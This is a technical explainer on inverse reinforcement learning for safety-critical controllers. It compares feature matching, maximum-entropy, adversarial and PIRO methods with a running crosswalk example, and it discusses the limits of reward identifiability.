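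Takeovers come from test drives in which a trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes control when something seems about to go wrong. As Kalra and Paddock describe, developers then work out what the car would have done on its own and whether it would have crashed. A takeover directly indicates that an expert found a situation unacceptable, which an ordinary demonstration never does. The drawback is that a partly trained controller has to drive among the public. Takeovers can also be unnecessary if the operator is nervous, or late if the operator is distracted. The crosswalk poses a worse problem because the operator can't see behind the van either. If the car passes at full speed and no one steps out, the operator may well do nothing, and the log will look as though an expert approved of the car's speed.

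Asking the experts takes little effort. Suppose the driver would give up 4 seconds to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone, but not a 1 in 100,000 chance. With the reward from the crosswalk example, this puts b between 40,000 and 400,000 times a, a range the 100 recordings can't establish on their own. However, few people have an intuitive sense of probabilities this small, and many will give the answer that sounds responsible. If the driver claims always to slow at a blocked crosswalk, the engineer should play back the 10 recordings in which they didn't and ask why, since they may have had a reason, such as being able to see under the van.

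### Learning from failed runs

Failed runs can serve as negative examples. Li and colleagues designed time-weighted contrastive reward learning for tasks with "trap states", from which the controller can no longer reach the goal. For example, a robot arm that pushes an object off the table can't finish the task.

The method begins with successful demonstrations only. It gives every state in a successful run a positive label and every state in a failed run a negative one. The size of the label depends on the time step t in a run of T steps:

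w(t) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ, where f = (e^(αt) − 1) / (e^(αT) − 1)

The setting α controls how sharply the weight rises towards the end of a run. For a run of 100 steps with α = 0.1, the weight is 3% at step 30, 29% at step 50 and 97% at step 70, so steps in the last third of a failed run get nearly full weight. A neural network learns to predict the labels, and its output is the reward. The engineer then trains a controller on this reward, runs it, adds its successes and failures to the data, and repeats.

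Li and colleagues compared the method with six others on eight simulated tasks. The scores are average returns, and higher is better.

| Task | Time-weighted method | Best of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 273 | 208 |
| TrapMaze-v1 | 253 | 196 |
| TrapMaze-v2 | 201 | 114 |
| MountainCar | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| HumanStand | 145 | 135 |
| Ant | 24.3 | 18.7 |
| PandaReach | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| PandaPush | −35 | −76 |

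The largest gains came in the second trap maze and in the pushing task, where mistakes are often irreversible. In the first trap maze, the researchers mapped the rewards that each method learned from 35 successful demonstrations. Three widely used methods that learn from successes alone (GAIL, AIRL and MaxEnt) did not identify the traps. Without the failed runs, the researchers' own method learned more slowly and ended with slightly lower performance.

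This is good evidence that failures help, but these failures came from the controller's own runs in a simulator, where they did no harm. The method also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Where successful and failed runs pass through the same state, the network learns roughly the average of their labels. Consider a car that draws level with the van at full speed, before anyone can tell whether a pedestrian is there. If 1 run in 10,000 ends in a collision, the average is 99.98% of the full positive label. If the engineer adds simulated collisions until half the runs fail, the average is zero. The reward for keeping speed therefore depends on the mix of runs in the data, not on how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid a collision.

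### What happens where the data are thin

A gap in the data can cause more than imprecision, because an optimisation program looks for the highest score it can find, including in states that score well only by mistake. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with simulated robot arms in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They trained a network on many tasks with known rewards to predict the reward for any state in a new task from behaviour on that task. When the states with known rewards did not cover everywhere a controller might go, the network sometimes produced rewards that the controller could exploit without doing the task.

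The amount of data made a large difference. On a task of picking up an object and placing it at a goal, a score of 1 meant reaching the goal and 0 meant getting no closer. Controllers trained on the inferred reward averaged 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 states per task. The average with the true reward was 0.90. Some of the drop is due to the network fitting poorly in general with so little data, rather than to exploitation. A reward inferred from demonstrations alone is probably at least as vulnerable, because no one has labelled any states.

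Schwarzer and colleagues suggest collecting further labels at the states that the controller visits during training. The coverage table also needs to include these states, because the first version counts only situations that the expert reached, and a new controller may reach others. At the crosswalk, it might save time by driving around the van into the oncoming lane. If the expert never did that, there may be no recordings of what can go wrong there.

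## Recovering a reward: the main algorithms

Once engineers know what the recordings leave out, they can fit a reward to the recorded behaviour. Nearly every algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, then repeatedly predicts how a controller with that reward would behave, compares the prediction with the recordings, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. The algorithms vary mainly in how they measure this difference and in how they predict the behaviour, and the prediction takes most of the computing time.

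### Matching the expert's feature counts

Ng and Russell began by working out which rewards make a known controller optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the average return the expert goes on to earn from state s. As Oh shows in a lecture on robot learning, the expert's action e is a best choice in s if, for every other action a,

Σ P(s′|s, e) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

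Each sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the transition model. V is a linear function of the rewards, so a standard linear-programming solver can find rewards that satisfy all these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, so Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Two of their three algorithms need the expert's action in every state, which recordings never provide.

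Abbeel and Ng needed only averages from the recordings. They defined a controller's feature expectations, µ, as its average discounted feature counts:

µ = average over runs of (φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …)

Here φ₀, φ₁ and so on are the lists of feature values at successive steps. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, the average return is w·µ, the sum of each weight times its count. Two controllers with the same counts earn the same average return whatever the weights are. If the counts differ and the squared weights sum to at most 1, the average returns differ by no more than the distance between the two lists of counts. The method can therefore match the expert's performance even when the expert's reward is unknown.

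The simplest version needs no special solver:

1. Average the feature counts over the recordings to get µE.
2. Pick any controller, simulate it to get its feature counts, and call these m.
3. Set w = µE − m. Stop if the length of w is below a tolerance ε.
4. Find the controller with the highest return for the reward w·φ, and simulate it to get its counts µ.
5. Move m to the point nearest µE on the line through m and µ, and go back to step 3.

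In the maximum-margin version, a quadratic-programming solver replaces the projection. It finds the weights of length at most 1 that maximize the margin t by which the expert's return exceeds that of every controller found so far. The loop stops when t ≤ ε.

At the crosswalk, an engineer can count delay in units of 4 seconds so that both features lie between 0 and 1. Slowing then has the counts (1, 0) and keeping speed has (0, 0.0001). The expert, who slowed at 90 of 100 crossings, has (0.9, 0.00001). If the algorithm starts from a controller that always keeps speed, step 3 gives w = (0.9, −0.00009), which rewards the car for delay. The best controller for this reward always slows. The expert's counts lie exactly on the line between these two controllers, so the next w is zero and the loop stops. The result is a mixture that uses the slowing controller for 90% of runs and the other for 10%.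 *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* gives a way to turn such a mixture into a single controller with the same return. The mixture matches the expert's counts exactly, but the reward that produced it should not be reused.

Abbeel and Ng also proved a bound on how many recorded runs are enough. It is about 12,000 for ten features, 95% confidence and an error of at most a tenth of the largest possible return. This is a worst case, and in their grid experiments a handful of runs brought the controllers close to the expert's performance. The tolerance, ε, is a bigger problem for safety. With ε = 0.01, the loop may stop at a controller that has one more collision per 100 runs than the expert. A car that never slows at the crosswalk has one collision per 10,000 runs, so collisions there are too rare to affect when the loop stops.

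The method does better when collisions are common. Abbeel and Ng tested it in a simulated car that was faster than all the other traffic, using two minutes of driving in each of five styles. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a careful driver who hit no one, +0.234 for a driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible, and +0.009 for one who stayed in the middle lane and ignored the cars ahead. The careful driver's recording contained no collisions, but the controllers that the algorithm tried along the way presumably had many, and the comparison pushed the weight below zero. Simulated failures can therefore provide information that is missing from the recordings. This is not guaranteed, and it did not happen in Zhou and Li's grid.

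Maximum margin planning, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as a generalisation of this method, requires a wider margin over controllers that behave less like the expert. It also penalises shortfalls from the margin instead of forbidding them, so that an imperfect expert doesn't force all the weights to zero. It still works poorly when no reward makes the expert's behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, as with the driver at the crosswalk, who acted differently in situations that look identical in the data.

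### The maximum-entropy model

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) handled inconsistent experts by giving every trajectory a probability. Many distributions reproduce the expert's average feature counts. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because any other would include preferences that the feature counts don't support.

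The derivation is easiest when each action fully determines the next state. Let p(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ, f(τ) its feature counts, and f̄ the expert's average counts. The task is to maximise −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ p(τ) = 1. With Lagrange multipliers w and λ for the two conditions, setting the derivative for each p(τ) to zero gives:

−ln p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0

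p(τ) = e^(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ e^(w·f(τ))

The multipliers w are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

To fit the weights, the engineer maximises the average log-likelihood of the recordings:

L(w) = w·f̄ − ln Z(w)

The derivative of ln Z(w) is Σ p(τ) f(τ), the feature counts that the model predicts. The gradient of L is therefore:

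f̄ − Σ p(τ) f(τ)

The gradient of L is the demonstrated counts minus the expected counts. If the expert spends more time in the right lane than the model predicts, the weight on the right lane goes up. L has no false peaks, so gradient ascent can't get stuck short of the best fit. The same gradient also works when the reward is a neural network. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses the difference between demonstrated and expected visits to each state as the error signal and backpropagates it through the network.

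Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the model used 22 features such as road type and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. These are modest gains over a simple baseline, but the model also gives the probability of every route, which maximum margin planning can't do.

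The maximum-entropy model also has the advantage of comparing whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. A model that bases the probability of each action on the best return available afterwards gives those two routes 25% each and the third 50%, although the driver has no reason to prefer it. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

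### When outcomes are random

The model needs a correction when chance affects what happens next. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with chance by multiplying each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its random outcomes, an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. At the crosswalk, randomness is the whole reason for slowing. The approximation gives these relative weights:

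slow: e^(−4a)

keep speed: 0.9999 + 0.0001 e^(−b)

However large b is, the second line can't fall below 0.9999, so even an infinite penalty for collisions raises the odds of slowing by only 0.01%. The approximation can explain a driver who slows 90% of the time only if a is negative, meaning that the driver enjoys delay. This happens because the approximation averages the exponentials over the outcomes, which in effect lets a driver who keeps speed choose the outcome without a collision.

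*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, calls the treatment of random outcomes one of the model's main theoretical drawbacks and points to maximum causal entropy as the repair. In this version, the program averages the return over the outcomes first and applies the exponential afterwards, so the probability of an action depends only on what the expert could know when choosing it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the most popular formulation in the field. For a problem with a manageable number of states, the algorithm is short:

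1. Start with all weights w at zero, and set V(s) = 0 after the last step.
2. Work backwards through the steps, computing Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) and V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s, a), where the second sum runs over the actions.
3. Set the probability of each action to π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
4. Work forwards from the starting states, using π and P to compute how likely each state is at each step, and add up the discounted features to get the expected counts µ.
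5. Change w by η(µE − µ), where η is a small step size, and repeat from step 2 until the counts match.

The backward pass is the ordinary method for finding an optimal controller, but with the maximum replaced by a "soft" maximum. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that every local maximum of the likelihood is still a global one, and that the gradient is still the demonstrated counts minus the expected counts.

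When outcomes are random and recordings are few, the engineer should calculate µE from what the recorded actions would cause on average, rather than from the recorded outcomes. The 100 crossings include no collisions, but no finite b makes the model's count exactly zero, so fitting to the raw count would push b upwards forever. Keeping speed at 10 crossings out of 100, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pedestrian each time, gives an expected 0.00001 collisions per crossing. Ziebart and colleagues also recommend removing this kind of noise to make better use of limited data.

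### Fitting the crosswalk

Slowing has an average return of −4a, and keeping speed has −0.0001b. In the corrected model, the odds of slowing are therefore:

ln [P(slow) / P(keep speed)] = 0.0001b − 4a

The driver slowed nine times as often as not, so the best fit has 0.0001b − 4a = ln 9, or about 2.20. This is one equation with two unknowns, so many rewards fit equally well. Gradient ascent still returns a single answer, which depends on details unrelated to the driver.

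The gradients are:

for a: −4 × (0.9 − P(slow))

for b: 0.0001 × (0.9 − P(slow))

With equal step sizes, *a* always moves 40,000 times as far as *b*, because delay occurs at almost every crossing and collisions are very rare. The run below starts from zero with η = 0.1.

| Step | a | b | P(slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.160 | 0.0000040 | 65% |
| 2 | −0.258 | 0.0000065 | 74% |
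| 3 | −0.323 | 0.0000081 | 78% |
| 50 | −0.549 | 0.0000137 | 90% |

This reward fits the expert's behavior perfectly, but it is absurd. It gives the car 0.55 for each second of delay and penalizes a collision so lightly that 25 millionths of a second of delay would offset the penalty. The car would behave like the expert at this crosswalk, but it would also slow 90% of the time on an open road where no one could step out.

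Scaling the features fixes part of the problem. Suppose the engineer measures delay in units of 4 seconds and counts each collision as 10,000. Both features then average 1 under the action that causes them, and both weights change at the same rate. In the original units, the weights are a = −0.27 and b = 11,000. The reward now penalizes collisions heavily, but it still increases with delay.

The engineer can also forbid a negative a, since few drivers like waiting at a crosswalk. Without scaling, this constraint helps little, because the fit then depends on b alone, and b rises by only 4 millionths per step. After a million steps, b has reached about 4, and P(slow) is still 50%. With both scaling and the constraint, the run settles at a = 0 and b = 22,000 within 100 steps of size 1.

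| Setup | a | b | P(slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | −0.55 | 0.00001 | 90% |
| Scaled features | −0.27 | 11,000 | 90% |
| Original features, a ≥ 0, after a million steps | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| Scaled features, a ≥ 0 | 0 | 22,000 | 90% |
| Scaled features, multiplicative steps | 0.10 | 26,000 | 90% |

The last row uses the type of update that Ziebart and colleagues chose for the taxi data. It multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it, so a weight never changes sign. The result looks the most sensible of the five because it penalizes both delay and collisions, but it depends on starting both scaled weights at 1. If they start at 0.1, a ends up at about 0.001 and b at 22,000, so a second of delay matters roughly 70 times less, relative to a collision, than it does in the last row. To learn the driver's weight on delay, the engineer needs recordings in which the driver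 trades time against something more common than a collision, such as hard braking.

Scaling and sign constraints are worth using in any fit that includes a rare hazard. An engineer should also read the weights in their original units, because four of these five rewards have the same likelihood.

### When there are too many trajectories to sum

Each pass of the exact algorithm takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, work out this cost for a method that uses the maximum-entropy model to infer forbidden states as well as rewards. The cost is manageable on their small grid, but a car described by six quantities with 50 levels each has over 15 billion states, so larger problems need an approximation to Z or to the expected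 counts.

One option is to use a finite list of candidate plans. A motion planner proposes, say, 200 ways to drive the next five seconds, and the model assigns each a probability proportional to e^return. Ziebart and colleagues similarly restricted the taxi model to a fixed class of reasonably good routes. *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) uses the features of the single most likely trajectory in place of the average. Both methods are fast, but if the planner proposes only safe plans, the model can't learn how bad the unsafe ones are. For example, if no candidate comes within a metre of a pedestrian, the weight on a feature for doing so gets no gradient. The engineer should therefore add some dangerous plans to the list.

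Control engineers have long studied the same problem as inverse optimal control, and their methods suit machines whose motion is smooth. Instead of comparing a demonstration with every alternative, they examine the return in its immediate neighbourhood. Suppose a driver passes a 20-metre stretch of parked cars at a steady speed v, and the reward is −a × (time) − c × v². The time is 20/v. If the driver chose the best speed, a small change in v should not improve the reward, so its slope is zero:

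20a/v² − 2cv = 0, and therefore c = 10a/v³

At 5 m/s this gives c = 0.08a from one demonstration, without solving for an optimal controller. With many features and noisy data, the engineer fixes one weight to rule out the all-zero answer, then looks for the weights that bring the slope closest to zero, because none make it exactly zero.

A probabilistic version approximates the return around the demonstrated actions by a quadratic. The sum in Z then becomes an integral with a known solution, and the log-likelihood of the demonstration is

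½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| + constant

where g holds the slopes of the return with respect to each action and H its curvatures. The likelihood is high when the demonstration sits near the top of a sharp peak. The expert only has to be better than nearby alternatives, not better than all alternatives, so the method can use demonstrations that are good but not the best possible. It needs a model of the dynamics that the program can differentiate. It also can't learn about anything that lies outside the neighbourhood, such as the high contact forces that a careful surgeon avoids.

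Sampling is more general. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimates Z from sampled trajectories and trains a controller to produce them, because random motion would almost never resemble skilled behaviour. It weights each trajectory in inverse proportion to its probability under the sampler, which corrects for the uneven sampling. The method worked in simulation and on real robot arms. The same correction helps with rare events. An engineer can make a pedestrian step out in half of the simulated crossings instead of 1 in 10,000, and give each of those runs 0.0002 times its normal weight. This makes the estimate of the gradient for b far less noisy, but the gradient remains tiny, so the features still need scaling.

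Approximations can also make the recovered reward worse. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports experiments in which approximate gradients made reward learning worse, and gives a recursive algorithm for computing the gradients exactly. Engineers should test any approximation on a problem small enough to solve exactly.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial methods use a classifier instead of comparing feature counts. *Arbital's Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can already be read this way. In each round, the reward is a rule for telling the expert from the controllers found so far, and the next controller is the one that scores most like the expert under that rule. Modern versions use neural networks for both the classifier and the controller.

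The best-known adversarial method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A classifier estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert, and the controller learns to produce behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. If training succeeds, the classifier can no longer distinguish the controller's behaviour from the expert's and outputs ½ everywhere, so it contains no information about what the expert wants. GAIL therefore returns a controller but no usable reward that an engineer could inspect or optimise again for a different car.

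Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, changes the form of the classifier so that a reward survives. Its output is

D(s, a) = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s))

where π is the present controller and f is a learned score. When the two sides balance, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, the reward that merely copies the expert. AIRL therefore splits f into one part that depends only on the state and another that absorbs the effects of the dynamics, and keeps the first as the reward. The proof that this recovers the true reward assumes that outcomes are not random. That makes AIRL a doubtful choice for a hazard like the hidden pedestrian.

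Adversarial training is also unstable. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, attribute this to training the reward and the controller against each other, which makes the result sensitive to settings and to errors in either part. For a safety case, this means two runs on the same recordings may give different rewards.

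### Training without an adversary

Non-adversarial methods return to maximising the likelihood. In each round, they improve the controller a little instead of training it fully, then take one gradient step on the reward. Chen and colleagues show that several well-known methods of this kind maximise essentially the same quantity, the likelihood of the expert's behaviour.

The main distinction is whether the program stores a reward. Methods with an implicit reward, such as IQ-Learn, learn only the function Q(s, a) from the algorithm above, and the engineer can calculate the reward from it afterwards:

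r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Calculating the reward from Q is efficient, but Q already includes the effects of the dynamics, so the reward may be inaccurate when the dynamics change. Methods that train a separate reward function need more computation but are a better choice when someone has to inspect the reward or transfer it.

Trust Region Reward Optimization, the theoretical part of Chen and colleagues' work, is an explicit method with a guarantee that no update makes the fit worse. After each change in the reward, the new likelihood is at least

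(estimate using the old controller) − C × (largest change in the reward at any state and action)

The program picks the reward that maximises this lower bound. The bound equals the true likelihood when the reward doesn't change, so the likelihood can't fall. This guarantee assumes a finite number of actions, a bounded reward and a perfectly optimised controller in every round. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula for the constant C gives about a billion, so the permitted steps would be too small to be useful.

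Their practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces C with a coefficient that it adjusts during training, and uses an approximately optimised controller. The guarantee no longer strictly applies, but the results are good. Chen and colleagues gave each method one expert run per task (ten for the pen task) and measured the average return under the true reward over five attempts. ML-IRL in the table is an earlier non-adversarial method with an explicit reward.

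| Simulated task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 991 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 281 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,158 | 73 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 26.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
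| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | −9 | −594 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO scored highest of all the learning methods on eight of the nine tasks, counting several that the table leaves out. Its scores were still far from the expert's on the medium maze and pen tasks. It is also slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

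These scores measure the controller, and there is less evidence about the reward itself. On a 7 × 7 grid, the recovered reward closely resembled the true one, which was the negative distance to the goal. A reward that PIRO learned for a simulated lunar lander still worked in most cases after the researchers added wind. None of these tests involved a rare danger missing from the demonstrations. Better optimisation alone would not help with that, since even a perfectly stable algorithm would converge to a = −0.55 in the crosswalk example.

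### Choosing a method

If a few features capture the written requirements and the problem is small enough to compute the sums exactly, maximum causal entropy is the best starting point for a safety-critical controller because engineers can read the weights and reproduce the fit. A neural-network reward makes sense when no one can write down adequate features, but engineers then have to judge it by scoring runs with it.

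| Method | Need for a dynamics model | Data needs | How far engineers can inspect the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching (Abbeel and Ng) | Model or simulator, to find a new controller in each round | Often few runs | Readable weights, but possibly not the expert's |
| Maximum causal entropy, exact | Full transition probabilities | Few runs if there are few features | Readable weights |
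| Candidate plans | Enough to predict each plan's outcome | Moderate, plus a varied list of plans | Readable weights, tested only on the listed plans |
| Local inverse optimal control | Model that a program can differentiate | As little as one run | Readable weights, valid near the demonstrations |
| Guided cost learning | Simulator or real robot | Few demonstrations, many trial runs | Scores for runs, if the reward is a neural network |
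| GAIL | Simulator or real robot | Few demonstrations, many trial runs | No usable reward |
| AIRL | Simulator or real robot | Few demonstrations, many trial runs | Scores for runs; doubtful where outcomes are random |
| IQ-Learn (implicit reward) | None for training; a model or observed next states to calculate the reward | Few demonstrations, usually with trial runs | Scores for steps, tied to the original dynamics |
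| PIRO (explicit reward) | Simulator or real robot | One to ten demonstrations in the published tests, many trial runs | Scores for states and actions; easy to plot on small problems |

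## What demonstrations cannot settle, and how to plan under that doubt

Four of the five rewards fitted to the crosswalk recordings had the same likelihood, and more recordings of the same kind would not distinguish them. Even unlimited data only show how often the expert takes each action in each state, and many rewards lead to the same frequencies, so researchers call the reward partially identifiable. This matters mainly when conditions change, because rewards that lead to the same behavior under the old conditions can lead to different behavior under the new ones.

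### Rewards that no recording can tell apart

If the engineer assumes that the expert is optimal, the all-zero reward that Ng and Russell had to exclude fits any recording. The recording also cannot determine the reward's scale, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal controllers unchanged. Models in which the expert usually takes the better action rule out the zero reward, since under that reward the driver would slow down at 50% of crossings instead of 90%. These models also determine the scale, provided that the engineer knows how consistent the expert is.

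Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which other changes have no effect on behaviour. The best known is potential-based shaping:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the next one, and Φ can assign any number to each state. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which no controller can change. Suppose γ = 0.99 and Φ is 10 when a catheter touches the vessel wall and 0 otherwise. The new reward adds 9.9 points for making contact and deducts 10 for breaking it one step later. Discounting reduces that deduction to 9.9, so the two cancel. The optimal controller is the same as before, although an engineer reading the reward would think it encouraged touching the wall.

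Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes also leaves the predicted behavior unchanged, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. At the crosswalk, suppose a = 0.1 and b = 25,970, so that the reward for keeping speed averages −2.6. A reward that gives 10,000 points for a collision and deducts 3.6 for every fast crossing without one has the same average, so it predicts the same driving. But if pedestrians stepped out once in 100 crossings, its average for keeping speed would rise to about +96, and a controller optimal for this reward would never slow. A reward built only from delay and collisions can't take this form, but a neural network that scores outcomes directly can. This is a good reason to prefer a few meaningful features.

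Demonstrations don't constrain the reward in states the expert couldn't reach. If a car's speed limiter is set at 100 km/h, its recordings are consistent with any reward for driving at 150 km/h.

States that the expert could reach but avoids are more important for safety. Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write out every reward that fits an expert who visits all the states:

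r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a)

Given the dynamics and discount factor, a reward function is fixed by V, the value of each state, and A, the value of each action minus the value of the state it is taken in. The demonstrations place no limit on V. If the expert is optimal, A is zero for the actions the expert takes and zero or negative for the others. An action that a surgeon never takes may therefore be slightly worse than the alternatives or catastrophic, and the recordings fit both. Under maximum causal entropy, A must equal a constant times the logarithm of the action's probability, so the recordings determine how much worse each action is. With 100 states and 5 actions, the set of reward functions that fit the recordings has 500 dimensions if the expert is optimal and 100 under maximum causal entropy. But the extra information comes entirely from the expert's mistakes,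 and a careful expert makes few of the dangerous ones.

### What the engineer assumes about the expert

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse the three most common models of how an expert chooses. One of these, the Boltzmann-rational model, makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the best return available after that action and β measures how consistent the expert is. When there is only one decision, as at the crosswalk, it gives the same probabilities as the maximum causal entropy model.

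| Assumption about the expert | What perfect data determine in the same environment | Errors in the assumption that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The optimal controllers, if the data show every optimal action | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all controllers | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | The ranking of all controllers | A wrong value for the expert's consistency |

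When a safety requirement rules out the best controller, the engineer needs the full ranking to know which of the rest is best. If only the optimal controllers matter, the Boltzmann model still identifies them when the expert doesn't behave exactly as it assumes, as long as the expert takes every action occasionally and the best action most often.

None of this carries over to a new environment. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all controllers alike, to 1, when they are opposites. They prove that if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change at all, some rewards that fit the old behaviour differ by 1 in the new setting. For example, if an engineer fits the catheter's reward at γ = 0.99 and optimises it at γ = 0.9, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each brief touch of the wall earns 0.9 points. Because Φ can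 be arbitrarily large, a much smaller change in γ can have the same effect.

The same thing happens when the environment stays the same but the engineer's model of it is wrong. Skalse and Abate show that, for all three models of the expert, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the recovered reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, a distance at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

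At the crosswalk, the engineer uses the traffic count, in which pedestrians step out once in 10,000 crossings, but the driver acts on a guess. For any given a, the fit makes b ten times too large if the driver believes the rate is once in 1,000 crossings, and ten times too small if the driver believes it is once in 100,000. Making b too small is the dangerous error, and the engineer could not detect it from the recordings.

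These theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, so they probably overstate the problem for a reward with a few sensible features. Another of Skalse and Abate's negative results, that tiny changes in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors, relies on rewards very close to zero. Chan, Critch and Dragan, whose experiments they cite, did find large errors when the model of the expert was wrong, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Modelling known human habits, such as overweighting the near future, therefore seems worthwhile. Learning the habits and the reward together from the same recordings is much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because some simple explanations are badly wrong.

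### When a second environment narrows the set

Demonstrations from a second environment help if the change alters the trade-off the expert faces. With a pedestrian rate p, the log-odds of slowing are pb − 4a. Recordings at one rate give one equation, and recordings at a different rate give another. Suppose the same driver slows at half of the crossings on a quieter street where the rate is 1 in 100,000. The two equations are:

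0.0001b − 4a = 2.20

0.00001b − 4a = 0

They give b ≈ 24,400 and a ≈ 0.06. A street with the same pedestrian rate but a longer delay would also have worked.

A second street with the same rate and the same delay adds nothing, even if it looks different. A very dangerous street adds little, because a driver who slows every time shows only that pb is well above 4a. The most useful streets are those where the driver's choice is uncertain. Even with 100 crossings on each street, sampling error leaves a 95% range for b of about plus or minus 35%, and the range for a still includes zero. The calculation also assumes that the driver knows how the rates differ.

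### One tile removed

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) show that even a small change in the environment can matter. Their simulated robot moves on a grid and has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. They fitted a maximum-entropy reward to demonstrations, using features for lava, charging tiles and whether the robot is wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, the best path under this reward avoids the lava and reaches a charger.

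Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues then removed the charging tile in the top left corner and kept everything else the same. Another safe path to a charger remained, but the best path under the same reward now ran through lava. The likely reason is discounting. At γ = 0.69, arriving six steps later reduces the value of a charger by 89%, so a longer detour can lower the total reward by more than the recovered penalty for lava. They note that a different discount factor would fix the problem in this grid, but someone would have to notice it first.

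This example shows that a complete list of features is not enough. Lava was one of the features, but the demonstrations didn't determine its weight precisely enough for the new grid. The example is a single constructed case, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

### Three rewards for the same driver

The crosswalk recordings fit each of these three rewards equally well:

| Reward | Delay weight a | Collision weight b | Delay as bad as one collision |
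|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 25,970 | 72 hours |
| B | 1 | 61,970 | 17 hours |
| C | −0.55 | 0 | None |

C is the absurd result of fitting without scaled features. At the original crosswalk, all three predict that the driver slows 90% of the time. At other crosswalks they differ:

| A pedestrian steps out | A: slows | B: slows | C: slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 crossings | 46% | 3% | 90% |
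| Once in 10,000 crossings | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Once in 100 crossings | Practically always | Practically always | 90% |

On the quiet street, B slows least even though it has the largest collision weight, because its delay weight is ten times A's. On the busy street, a driver who behaved as C predicts would maintain speed in one of every ten crossings and hit someone about once in 1,000 crossings.

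These figures describe the fitted model of the driver. A controller that always takes the action with the higher average return would slow every time at the original crosswalk under all three rewards. On the quiet street, it would keep its speed under A and B but slow under C. Engineers can design tests to tell the three apart, but the fit gives no reason to prefer any of them.

### Keeping every candidate

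Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. The engineer starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the recordings:

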